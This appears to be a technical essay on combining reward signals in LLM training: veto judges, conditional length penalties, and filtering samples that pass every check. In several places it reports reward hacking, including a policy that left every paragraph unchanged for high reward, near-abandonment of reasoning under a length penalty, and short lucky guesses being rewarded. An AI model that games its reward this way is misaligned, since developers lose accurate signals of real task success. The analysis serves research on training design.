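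False alarms do more harm under a veto than under an average, because a good response loses its whole reward. Suppose only one of eight responses solves a hard coding task, and the judge wrongly flags that response. All eight then get zero, and the policy learns nothing from the task. If two responses solve it and the judge wrongly flags one, training makes the flagged solution less likely, along with the six failures.

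CARE measures this risk most directly. Two stronger models audited its judge's decisions. In 95.2% of cases, both agreed that the judge had found a real exploit, and in 4.3% both disagreed. Without the anchor, those figures were 65.3% and 17.6%. Human reviewers checked 200 cases and found a similar difference. The less reliable vetoes did worse than the fixed rubric on InfoBench and FollowBench, so an inaccurate veto can be worse than none.

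The audit concerns whether the exploits were real, but a judge can also apply a sensible veto to the wrong response. In the check by Huang and colleagues, the judge is given the response but not the user's question. It checks for several patterns, including phrases such as "this article is" followed by praise. If a user asked for an opinion on an article, a good reply could match that pattern and score zero.

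Some traits are faults only for certain prompts. A photographic look is correct when the user wants a photograph, so Ban and colleagues used a model to identify in advance which faults mattered for each prompt. When they applied the veto to every prompt, the win rate fell from 63.5% to 55.9% with their own preference model but barely changed with PickScore.

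## Rewards for short answers that count only when the answer is correct

A veto suits a fault that spoils a response. Excess length does not spoil a correct answer, so a conditional reward suits it better.

### Why developers train for brevity

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. Reinforcement learning on correctness tends to make the chain longer. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI on its reasoning model, describes responses growing significantly longer during training. Performance improved too, but long reasoning uses a lot of compute, and people often dislike it. Some of it is clearly unnecessary. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025), a small open reasoning model reasoned for more than a page when asked "How much is 1+1?"

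Subtracting a little reward for every token can lead a model to shorten its answers rather than get them right, because a wrong answer can save tokens as easily as a right one and writing less is much easier than solving the problem. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this happening in a recommender model graded on the quality of the queries it writes. Quality started at 65.5%, with a median of 52 reasoning tokens. Training on quality alone raised it to 73.2%, with 62 tokens. The developers then added a length penalty that applied to good and bad queries alike. At first, quality was 72.8% with only 6 tokens, but then the model almost stopped reasoning. The share of outputs with explicit reasoning fell from 72.0% to 0.2%, and quality ended at 64.8%, slightly below where it had started.

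An unconditional length penalty, which applies whether or not the answer is correct, does not always harm training. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) tested a penalty proportional to response length on small models learning to multiply a list of inputs. Applying the penalty to a late pretraining checkpoint, which could already give correct answers of medium length, produced an accurate and fast model. Training failed when the penalty was applied to an earlier checkpoint. An unconditional penalty therefore seems safest when the model can already produce short correct answers, and developers can't count on that for every prompt.

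### The formulas

The Kimi rule compares the length $L_i$ of each response with the shortest and longest responses to the same prompt:

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{L_i - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

The length score $\lambda_i$ ranges from 0.5 for the shortest response to $-0.5$ for the longest. A correct response gets $\lambda_i$ as its length reward, whether positive or negative. A wrong one gets $\min(0, \lambda_i)$, so it earns no bonus for brevity but still loses reward if its length is past the midpoint between the shortest and longest. Training multiplies the length reward by a weight and adds it to the correctness reward.

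Arora and Zanette penalise the length of correct answers only:

$$R = C\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L - m}{s}\right)\right)$$

Here $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\alpha$ is at least 0 and less than 1, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of length among the correct responses to that prompt. The logistic function $\sigma$ keeps the penalty below $\alpha$, so even a very long correct answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

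*Truncation* is a simpler method that cuts off every response at a token limit during training and gives unfinished responses no reward. This makes the reward an AND rule, since a response must be both correct and within the limit to earn it.

The conditional reward that Liu and colleagues tested pays 1 for a correct answer and adds a bonus if the correct answer is also within a limit. Finally, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* proposes Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR³, which divides the task reward $R$ by a number that grows with relative length:

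$$\hat R = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\, L/\bar L}$$

where $\bar L$ is the average length of all the responses in the group.

The next table shows the rewards these rules give to four responses to one prompt. The limit is 4,000 tokens. The unconditional and conditional bonuses have weight 1, the Kimi length reward has weight 0.5, and $\alpha$ is 0.2 for Arora and Zanette and 0.33 for GR³.

| Response | Unconditional bonus | Kimi k1.5 | Arora and Zanette | Truncation | Conditional bonus | GR³ |
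|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 2 | 1.25 | 0.95 | 1 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | 1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 6,000 tokens | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Apart from the unconditional bonus, the Kimi rule is the only one that distinguishes between wrong answers by length.

That distinction matters most when every response to a prompt is wrong. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then cancels the weight on length, so even a small weight can push strongly towards short wrong answers. The Kimi team's algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a small weight keeps that push small.

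*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) objects that the Kimi rule encourages wrong responses to be shorter and could intensify reward hacking. When the GR³ researchers tried the rule, training collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the additive form, but they used standard GRPO, whose division by the standard deviation may have contributed.

Researchers still disagree about what to do with long wrong answers. *ERR+* (2026) keeps the Kimi asymmetry, penalising a wrong answer only if it is longer than its group's average. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) instead rewards longer attempts when the answer is wrong, to encourage the model to explore other lines of reasoning. In its training runs, correct responses got shorter and wrong ones got longer.

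The Kimi team also found that a length penalty could slow early training, so it trained without one first and added it later. To make a version with short reasoning, the team ran a separate training phase with the penalty and a much lower length limit. The short-reasoning model scored 60.8% on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, compared with 77.5% for the long-reasoning one. The team combined several techniques to make the short-reasoning model, so the gap does not measure the effect of the penalty alone.

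### Penalising only correct answers

Arora and Zanette trained two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, for 100 steps on 3,200 maths problems. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the larger model's average response on MATH fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1%. With $\alpha = 0.2$, its average response on AIME fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and its accuracy fell by 2%. Responses after training with $\alpha = 0.2$ were 77% shorter on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, than after the same training without a penalty, but only 22% shorter on the harder AIME problems. With $\alpha = 0.4$, responses shortened so quickly that accuracy dropped further.

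Arora and Zanette also prove that the policy with the highest average reward answers every question correctly. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 and a correct one gets at least $1-\alpha$, so moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones always raises the average reward. The proof assumes that every prompt has some correct response and that the policy can assign any probability to any response.

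As with CGPO's checks, a real policy may have to choose between styles of answering. If a model solves 60% of problems with long reasoning and 55% with short reasoning, the rewards in the table give averages of $0.60 \times 0.85 = 0.51$ and $0.55 \times 0.95 = 0.52$, so training favours the less accurate style. The loss of accuracy is limited because a policy's average reward always lies between $1-\alpha$ times its accuracy and its full accuracy. The policy with the highest average reward therefore has at least $1-\alpha$ times the best accuracy the model can reach, or 80% of it when $\alpha = 0.2$.

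Choosing a small $\alpha$ helps only if the training algorithm preserves the scale of the reward. Suppose every response to a prompt is correct, with rewards spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. The mean is $1-\alpha/2$ and the standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the group advantage of the shortest response is

$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

whatever $\alpha$ is. In Arora and Zanette's test, dividing by the standard deviation made both length and accuracy fall sharply. They left that step out of their method.

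### The test on DeepSeek-R1-7B

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, standardises each reward separately because GRPO can give a response the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. In a group of two, if one response earns both rewards and the other earns neither, the first gets an advantage of $+1.41$ under GDPO and $+0.71$ under GRPO. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the batch.

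The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model for 500 steps on about 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per prompt and a target length of 4,000 tokens. They gave correctness a weight of 1 and tried four weights for the length reward, first applying it to every answer and then only to correct ones. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME and the share of responses over the target. Before training, the model's accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of its responses were over the target.

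| Length reward | Weight | GRPO: accuracy (%) | GRPO: over target (%) | GDPO: accuracy (%) | GDPO: over target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 1 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Unconditional | 0.75 | 51.2 | 2.5 | 54.4 | 1.5 |
| Unconditional | 0.5 | 52.1 | 2.3 | 53.8 | 0.8 |
| Unconditional | 0.25 | 53.3 | 4.9 | 54.7 | 3.9 |
| Conditional | 1 | 53.3 | 29.2 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| Conditional | 0.75 | 55.5 | 38.3 | 56.0 | 31.9 |
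| Conditional | 0.5 | 56.5 | 43.8 | 57.7 | 32.1 |
| Conditional | 0.25 | 56.8 | 51.2 | 57.7 | 32.8 |

Lowering the weight of the unconditional length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 changed little. The policy still kept nearly every answer within the length target, because length is much easier to control than correctness. Giving the reward only to correct answers, at full weight, raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO. It also produced many more long answers, at least partly because wrong answers no longer earned a reward for being short, and nearly half the answers on AIME were wrong.

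Under GRPO, an unconditional reward with a weight of 0.25 matched the gate's accuracy of 53.3%, and only 4.9% of answers exceeded the target length, compared with 29.2% under the gate. A developer satisfied with that accuracy would do better with the small unconditional reward.

The gate's advantage lies at higher accuracies. None of the eight unconditional runs matched the accuracy the model had before training, whereas seven of the eight conditional runs exceeded it. Liu and colleagues did not try unconditional weights below 0.25, which might have closed some of the gap. The 2024 AIME also has only 30 questions, so a single question is worth 3.3 points. But the average over five maths benchmarks points the same way. At a weight of 0.25, the conditional reward was ahead by 1.8 points under GRPO and 1.9 under GDPO, again with more long answers. (Li and colleagues also compared gated and summed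 rewards for brevity, in a wider set of experiments.)

GDPO kept answers shorter than GRPO did with the same conditional reward, probably because standardising each reward separately magnifies a rare success. Suppose 8 of 16 responses are correct and only one of those is short. Under GRPO, the short correct response gets an advantage of 2.36 and each long correct one gets 0.72. Under GDPO, before the batch rescaling, the figures are 4.87 and 0.74, so the short answer's lead is much larger and the long correct answers still get a positive advantage.

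### Dividing the reward by relative length

GR³ multiplies the task reward by a length factor, $S = 1/(1 + \alpha L/\bar L)$. When the task reward is 0 or 1, this subtracts $1 - S$ from the reward for correct answers only. With $\alpha = 0.33$, a correct answer of average length loses about a quarter of its reward.

With fractional rewards, the gate is soft. Write $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ for the group means of $R$ and $S$. A response's product, minus the average product, is

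$$R(S - \mu_S) + \mu_S(R - \mu_R) - \mathrm{Cov}(R, S)$$

The first term multiplies the response's deviation in length score by its task reward. A response that scores 0.1 on the task therefore gets a tenth of the length adjustment that a perfect response with the same deviation gets. If the deviation were added instead, both would get the same adjustment.

The researchers compared several rewards after 800 training steps on a small reasoning model.

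| Training reward | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | AIME tokens | MATH accuracy (%) | MATH tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| GR³ | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |
| Truncation at 8k tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Truncation at 4k tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Arora and Zanette, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Arora and Zanette, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |

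GR³ was more accurate than training on correctness alone and used about a third fewer tokens on AIME. The paper's explanation is that long, repetitive responses spread the learning signal over many tokens that do not matter. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower with GR³ (41.6) than without it (42.4), though GR³ reduced its token use from 10,956 to 7,504.

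Arora and Zanette's penalty did well on AIME and badly on the easier MATH problems. The GR³ researchers attribute this to the division by $s$, the spread of lengths. If the correct answers to an easy question all have about 500 tokens, with a standard deviation of 10, then 10 extra tokens cost as much as 2,000 extra tokens on a hard question with a standard deviation of 2,000. The model therefore compresses easy answers far too much. Asked to rotate the complex number $7+2i$ by 90 degrees, the model trained this way wrote a single line of working and answered $-2i$. (The correct answer is $-2+7i$.)

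Another cause may be dividing by the standard deviation of the reward, as standard GRPO does. Raising $\alpha$ twentyfold, from 0.01 to 0.2, barely changed the length of the responses, which is what Arora and Zanette's calculation predicts when training includes this division. The comparison therefore probably tests their formula with the division they warned against, and for eight times as many training steps as they used.

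GR³ also needs a well-chosen $\alpha$. In a separate sweep on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, AIME accuracy was 34.9% with $\alpha = 1$, 45.2% with 0.33 and 43.2% with 0.1. The lowest penalty, $\alpha = 0.1$, gave the longest responses, at 10,759 tokens, but not the best accuracy.

### Hard gates and continuous scores

GR³ also trains chat models, whose rewards come from a reward model and can take any value between 0 and 1. It tests a hard gate that applies a length penalty only to responses scoring above a threshold. At every threshold tested, the policy earned less task reward than under ordinary GRPO, and its responses became shorter than the original model's.

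The researchers attribute the result to the sudden drop in reward at the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the penalty for an average-length response is 0.25. A response scoring 0.49 keeps its 0.49, while a slightly better one scoring 0.51 drops to 0.26. Training discourages the policy from crossing the threshold, a reversal like the one near the cutoff in Llama 2's rule. A bonus for short responses above the threshold would avoid this, because crossing it could never lower the reward.

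However, the chat runs with GR³ used an $\alpha$ of only 0.00133. If the gated runs used the same value, the drop at the threshold would be about 0.001, which seems too small to explain the damage by itself. The experiment is evidence against this form of hard gate, but why it failed is less certain.

GR³ worked well in chat. It raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 92.8, while the average response grew from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens. Ordinary GRPO reached 90.6 with an average of 2,343 tokens.

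### Penalties for long correct answers

A conditional reward can still give a long correct answer a negative advantage when its group contains short correct ones. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), three of six responses are correct, and each of these has an advantage of 1 without a length penalty. A penalty that reduces their rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2 gives the longest one an advantage of $-0.17$, so training makes it less likely even though the other three responses are wrong. *SmartThinker* (2026) warns that this can suppress exploratory reasoning that complex tasks need.

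Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, encountered the problem while training Metis-1.6, a pair of small models built by a single researcher. Once more than two-thirds of a group's responses were correct, the length reward started to penalize correct solutions for being long. Such a threshold can arise if a short correct answer earns 1.5 and a long correct one earns 1. The group's mean then exceeds 1 as soon as more than two-thirds of the responses are short and correct, which puts a long correct answer below average. Vollmer proves that this reversal occurs and fixes it with a one-line clamp. DRPO instead shrinks the learning signal for long correct answers without letting it turn negative.

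*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* shows that if every response in a group is correct, even a small length penalty (any $\alpha$ above zero) gives negative advantages to those longer than average, because advantages must average zero. GR³ drops such groups from training. For the remaining groups, the researchers choose the largest $\alpha$ at which a top-scoring response of average length almost always keeps an advantage of at least zero, though unusually long correct answers can still get negative advantages.

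Some of this is intended, since a brevity reward is supposed to make long answers less common where short ones work. The danger is that a policy learns to stop early in general, even on problems that need more reasoning. The truncation results are consistent with this concern, as cutting responses off at 4,000 tokens lowered scores by 8.5 points on AIME but by less than a point on MATH.

*The Halt Vector* (2026) found that adapting the length limit to each problem gave a training signal on more problems but did not lead to better training. It examined 3,000 problems with eight stored responses to each, and correct answers ran to about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones. A single length limit gave no training signal on about 52% of the problems. Setting each problem's limit at the 30th percentile of its own correct lengths cut that to about 1%. But when the researchers trained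 a model and tested it on AMC, another mathematics competition, an ordinary global penalty beat every per-problem limit, and none of the methods shortened responses much.

*DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, argues that the training algorithm matters more than the shape of the penalty. It attributes the poor accuracy of earlier truncation experiments to weak optimisation, and reports better trade-offs between accuracy and length than more complex penalties had achieved. Better optimisation evidently helps truncation, but it did not prevent a loss of accuracy on harder problems. When the GR³ researchers tested the published 7-billion-parameter DLER model, it scored 93.2% on MATH, up from 92.1% for the original model, but 49.5% on the harder 2024 AIME, down from 52.4%. Its AIME responses were a quarter as long as the original model's.

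### Short guesses that happen to be right

A correctness check usually covers only the final answer, so it cannot distinguish a lucky guess from a solution. Every rule in the first table gives the highest reward to the shortest correct response, and a guess is about as short as a response can be. Suppose a group contains a lucky guess, two long correct solutions and a wrong answer. Under the conditional bonus, their rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The guess gets an advantage of $+1.41$, and the two long solutions get an advantage of zero.

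Guessing usually fails, so whether it spreads depends on how its average reward compares with that of long reasoning. On a four-option question, an immediate guess earns an average of $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$ under the conditional bonus. A long solution earns 1 if it is correct, so guessing has the higher average reward whenever the model's reasoning succeeds less than half the time. Under Arora and Zanette's rule with $\alpha = 0.2$, guessing would average about 0.24, and long reasoning would do better if it succeeded more than about 28% of the time. A small bonus is therefore considerably less likely to encourage guessing than a large one.

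The Kimi team reduced the risk by removing questions that a model can guess. It excluded multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. It then asked a model to answer the others without reasoning, and dropped any that the model got right within eight attempts. If each guess has a 25% chance of success, a question stays in the set 10% of the time. With a 5% chance, it stays 66% of the time, so some guessable questions remain. The team's stated purpose was the general one of stopping wrong reasoning from earning a reward, but the screen matters more when short answers earn extra reward.

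### Recipes from 2026

*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a training recipe for a general-purpose reasoning model, with a length penalty that starts a set distance before the maximum output length. For a correct response, the recipe multiplies the penalty by the share of attempts at that problem that succeed. A long correct answer to a problem the model solves 25% of the time therefore loses a quarter as much as it would on a problem the model always solves. The recipe does not reduce the penalty for wrong answers or for responses that reach the maximum without finishing. Like the Kimi rule, it penalizes long failures more than short ones, but only near the maximum, so moderately long attempts lose nothing.

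NVIDIA has also used a conditional bonus. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) describes its method, GRLC, which adjusts the reward separately for the length of the reasoning and the length of the final answer. GRLC then gives a bonus to the response with the shortest reasoning and to the one with the shortest final answer, if their quality is good enough.

Outputs can also be too short. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that transcribes pages and is trained with a 34-part reward. A length gate multiplies seven content scores, reducing or removing their credit if the output is much longer or shorter than the reference text. Overlong output also receives a separate penalty, which for a 2,000-character page starts at 2,600 characters and reaches its maximum at 4,600. The developers left out a matching penalty for short output because it could give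 an empty transcription a higher reward than a half-finished one. With the gate alone, output that is too short can lose its content credit but can't score lower than output that earned none.

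## Keeping only samples that pass every check

Developers apply a filter before training. The model generates $n$ responses to a prompt, and the developers run every check on each one and discard any response that fails a check. They then fine-tune on all the remaining responses, or only on the best as ranked by a reward model. This combines the signals with an AND rule, so they discard a correct answer in the wrong format along with the wrong answers.

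### What the survivors look like

Suppose 9% of a model's attempts at a theorem are a standard valid proof, 1% are an unusual valid proof, and 90% are invalid. After filtering, the standard proof makes up 90% of the data and the unusual one 10%. The ratio between them is still nine to one, because the filter removes responses without reweighting the rest. In general, if $\pi$ is the original policy and $v(y)$ is 1 for a response that passes every check and 0 otherwise, the survivors follow the distribution

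$$p(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,v(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \Pr_{y\sim\pi}\big(v(y)=1\big)$$

where $Z$ is the pass rate. As Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, explain, no other distribution that always passes is as close to the original, measured by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi)$. The distance itself is easy to find. Every passing response has become $1/Z$ times as likely, so

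$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi) = -\log Z$$

A filter that passes a third of the responses gives a target with a KL of 1.1 from the original policy, and one that passes 2% gives a target with a KL of 3.9. Accepting a pass rate below 100% does not reduce the KL much. A bound in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) implies that going from a 2% pass rate to 90% takes a KL of at least 3.2. The paper warns that mining hard problems with many samples can move a policy much further than the usual limits on drift would allow.

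Fine-tuning on survivors approximates $p$ by minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which filters a reasoning model's own responses for safety, derives what a good fit buys. If that divergence is $\delta$ on some prompt, the new policy passes the filter on that prompt with a probability of at least $e^{-\delta}$, so $\delta = 0.1$ guarantees about 90%. (The guarantee is about the filter's verdicts, not about true safety, and $\delta$ is the distance to the whole distribution. A low loss on a few training examples doesn't establish it.)

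As the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward has the same target as fine-tuning, but it measures the distance in the opposite direction, as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,p)$. In the theorem example, a policy that always writes the standard proof is only 0.1 away from the target by this measure. It is infinitely far away by the fine-tuning measure, because it gives zero probability to the unusual proof, which the target includes.

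Kruszewski and colleagues think this is why reinforcement learning tends to make models more accurate but less varied. They tested methods between the two extremes on proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. Methods close to the fine-tuning measure did best at finding at least one proof in 256 attempts, while those close to the reinforcement-learning measure were more often right on a single attempt. Their method keeps sampling from the policy as it changes, whereas ordinary filtered fine-tuning, a special case of it, uses a fixed batch from the original model. The experiment therefore supports the general explanation more than it supports any particular filtering method.

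### How much data is left

Requiring responses to pass every check can discard most of them. Five independent checks that each pass 80% of responses together pass $0.8^5$, or about 33%. Real checks are rarely independent, however. If all five reject the same bad 20% of responses, 80% survive.

If a prompt has a joint pass rate of $a$, the chance that at least one of $m$ independent responses passes every check is $1-(1-a)^m$. *Heterogeneous Agentic Coevolution* (2026) uses this formula in its analysis of training on verified responses. With 16 responses per prompt, the formula gives the following values.

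| Joint pass rate | Chance of any survivor | Average number of survivors | KL from original policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 99.8% | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 81% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 2% | 28% | 0.32 | 3.9 |
| 0.5% | 8% | 0.08 | 5.3 |

Keeping only samples that pass every check underrepresents hard prompts in the data, even if nobody intends it. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 33% and half have 2%, and the developers train on every survivor, the hard half supplies about 6% of the examples. Keeping at most one survivor per prompt raises that to 22%. A prompt with a 2% pass rate needs 114 samples for a 90% chance of at least one survivor. Using an average pass rate across prompts in this calculation is a mistake, because an average of 2% could mean that one prompt in fifty always passes and the others never do, in which case more samples would not help.

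Samples that pass on hard prompts are also more likely to be wrong. For example, a check might accept 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. On a prompt the model gets right half the time, 95% of the samples that pass are correct, but this falls to 50% on a prompt it gets right only 5% of the time.

False rejects do more harm in filtering training data than in a system that regenerates an answer until one passes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) notes that in such a system, rejecting a correct answer lowers throughput but not precision. But if a matching program rejects answers written as fractions, it removes all of them from the training data, and the model learns only from what is left.

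### Filter first, then rank

The order of two pass-or-fail checks does not affect which responses survive. It affects only how much compute the checks use, so it makes sense to run a simple format check before a judge that needs more compute. Order can change which responses survive when one of the steps is a ranking, because a response's rank depends on which other responses are still in the pool.

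Suppose a third of the responses to a prompt pass, and the response the reward model scores highest is no more likely to pass than any other. Ranking 16 responses first and checking only the top one keeps the prompt in the training set a third of the time. Filtering first keeps it 99.8% of the time. The gap is wider if the reward model scores a faulty response highest, as Meta's did on the fraction problem with the lost minus sign. A developer with a slow judge can check responses in ranked order and stop at the first that passes, which gives the benefit of filtering first without judging every response.

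Ranking the survivors brings back a problem that the filter on its own does not have. However many responses the model writes, the survivors follow the same distribution $p$, and the KL from the original policy stays at $-\log Z$. Choosing the top one of $k$ survivors adds a further

$$\log k - \frac{k-1}{k}$$

if there are no ties. This is 0.8 for 5 survivors and 4.8 for 328, which is about what 1,000 samples yield at a 33% pass rate. So the selection pressure on the reward model keeps growing with $n$.

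Some responses may pass every check but have a flaw that makes the reward model badly overrate them. If one survivor in a thousand is like this, such responses make up 0.1% of the data when developers train on all the survivors. If they train only on the highest-scoring of 5 survivors, they pick a flawed response 0.5% of the time. That rises to 28% with 328 survivors, and to 96% with 10,000 samples before filtering. The checks still rule out everything they were built to catch, but the reward model's score alone determines which of the remaining responses is used. The same risk applies to CRRAFT, the CGPO optimiser that fine-tunes on the best passing response.

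Ranking also loosens the link between fitting the data and passing the checks. *Heterogeneous Agentic Coevolution* proves that if training takes the pass rate from $a$ to $a'$, then

$$\log\frac{a'}{a} \ge g - k_{\mathrm{sel}}$$

Here $g$ is the average rise in the log-probability of the selected responses, and $k_{\mathrm{sel}}$ is the KL between the selected distribution and the old policy's passing responses. Training on the full distribution of passing responses gives $k_{\mathrm{sel}} = 0$, so any positive $g$ guarantees a higher pass rate. Always picking the best of 5 gives $k_{\mathrm{sel}} = 0.8$, so the bound guarantees a gain only when $g$ exceeds 0.8, though the pass rate may well rise with a smaller $g$.

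### Filters in published recipes

OpenAI used a filter of this kind in the safety training of its o-series reasoning models, as *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes. The developers start with a model trained to be helpful without any safety data. They give it a prompt and the written safety policy for that kind of request, and it reasons about the policy and answers. A reward model that is also given the policy scores the results, and the developers use the scores to filter the examples. They then delete the policy text from the remaining prompts and fine-tune on these examples, so that the model learns to recall the policy without being shown it. Yuan and colleagues kept this stage for GPT-5's safe completions, with a judge that reads the policy and removes examples with unsafe answers.

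OpenAI's post doesn't give a rejection rate, but it does say that the same reward model supplies the reward in the reinforcement learning that follows. This seems like a weakness, because if the reward model wrongly accepts some kind of answer, that answer enters the fine-tuning data and reinforcement learning then rewards it again. The finished o1 model was better than GPT-4o at both resisting jailbreaks and avoiding needless refusals, but that comparison is between two whole models, so it doesn't show whether the filter contributed.

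The amount a safety filter has to remove depends on which model generates the data. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses the same method with stronger reasoning models as teachers for weaker ones, again filtering with a reward model, and finds that larger teachers generated safer responses to the training prompts.

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of open Japanese and English models, is the best source for counts. The developers used only fine-tuning followed by DPO, with no reinforcement learning. They had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b write reasoning and answers at low, medium and high effort. A program removed badly formatted samples, then gpt-oss-120b removed questions about the model itself and rated each remaining response from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality. The developers kept only responses that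 scored 5 on every criterion. The table shows the samples kept as a share of the prompts in four English sources.

| Source | Prompts | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technical questions | 100,000 | 64% | 81% | 90% |
| Chat | 30,000 | 74% | 83% | 85% |
| Instruction following | 31,670 | 69% | 82% | 85% |
| Maths | 50,000 | 54% | 72% | 63% |

These figures are only approximate pass rates. One Japanese source has more kept samples than prompts, so some prompts must have had more than one attempt. A safety set of 1,462 prompts has 202, 1,230 and 30 samples at the three effort levels. These add up to exactly 1,462, so most likely each prompt appears once, at one level, and the filter removed nothing. The 30 high-effort samples therefore probably don't mean that the judge rejected 98% of the high-effort attempts.

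The rule discards few samples, considering that it requires full marks on five scales. One reason is surely that the ratings are correlated, since a judge that rates an answer as accurate will seldom mark down its overall quality. A more worrying reason may be that gpt-oss-120b graded its own outputs. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* points out that a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the errors its own generator tends to make.

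The LLM-jp team was less strict with two-turn conversations. If only the second answer failed, the team kept the first turn and removed the second, much as a conditional reward still gives credit for a correct answer that is too long.

*ReThinker* (2026), a system that answers scientific questions using search and other tools, keeps an attempt for training only if it passes several checks. A judge discards any attempt with a wrong final answer. Other checks remove attempts with the wrong format, too few or far too many tool calls, or reasoning that contradicts the answer. The developers also rebalance the remaining attempts across the phases of reasoning, which counters one kind of skew that filtering can cause. Another check excludes attempts in which a tool call failed. This may make the model worse at recovering from failed calls, because the training data contains no examples of doing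 so.

Weaker responses can also be kept instead of discarded. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024), a survey, describes earlier work that labelled each one with a token for its reward level, so that the model could learn from poor text without learning to produce it by default.

Each of these filters judges examples one at a time, but a dataset can cause harm that no single example reveals. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that removing harmful actions from the fine-tuning data did not meaningfully lower the rate of misaligned behaviour after training. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

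### Rejecting whole groups of responses

A filter can also select which groups of responses to train on during reinforcement learning. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) builds its method, usually called DRO, around such a filter. The paper comes from a Microsoft and UCLA team, not the Meta group behind CGPO. DRO is for tasks where a good reference answer exists but no program can check a new one, such as revising a paragraph of a scientific paper to meet reviewers' comments.

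The main reward asks how far the model's reasoning would help it to produce the reference answer. After each chain of thought, the method reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of the reference. Most of those tokens are equally predictable whatever the reasoning was. In one example only three of them varied noticeably, and a plain average would drown them out. So the reward, called R3, gives more weight to tokens that vary:

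$$r_i = \sum_j w_j\, p_{ij}, \qquad w_j \propto e^{\omega\sigma_j}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of reference token $j$ after reasoning $i$ (clipped at both ends), $\sigma_j$ is its standard deviation across the group, and $\omega$ sets how sharply the weights favour variable tokens.

R3 compares the responses within a group, so it can't detect when all of them are bad. In the paragraph-revision task, some groups contained no real revision, but some of their responses still received a positive advantage. In one run, the policy ended up leaving every paragraph unchanged while receiving a high reward.

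Adding a rubric score may not fix this. Suppose four responses all leave the paragraph unchanged, so each scores 0.1 on the rubric, and their R3 rewards are 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.63. With equal weights, the group advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as with R3 alone, because subtracting the group mean removes any score that all the responses share.

DRO uses the rubric to reject the group instead. For each prompt, a frozen copy of the starting model writes up to ten yes-or-no criteria based on the reference answer, and the method confirms that the reference itself meets them. The policy writes 16 responses, and the frozen copy judges them. The group must get through two gates:

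- *Coverage*: at least one response in the group meets each criterion.
- *Consistency*: each of the four responses with the highest R3 meets at least 60% of the criteria.

If either gate fails, training skips the group. The prompt stays in the dataset and comes up again later, when the policy may do better. During training, the gates rejected 19.6% of groups in paragraph revision, 10.4% in medical questions and 7.2% in contract review.

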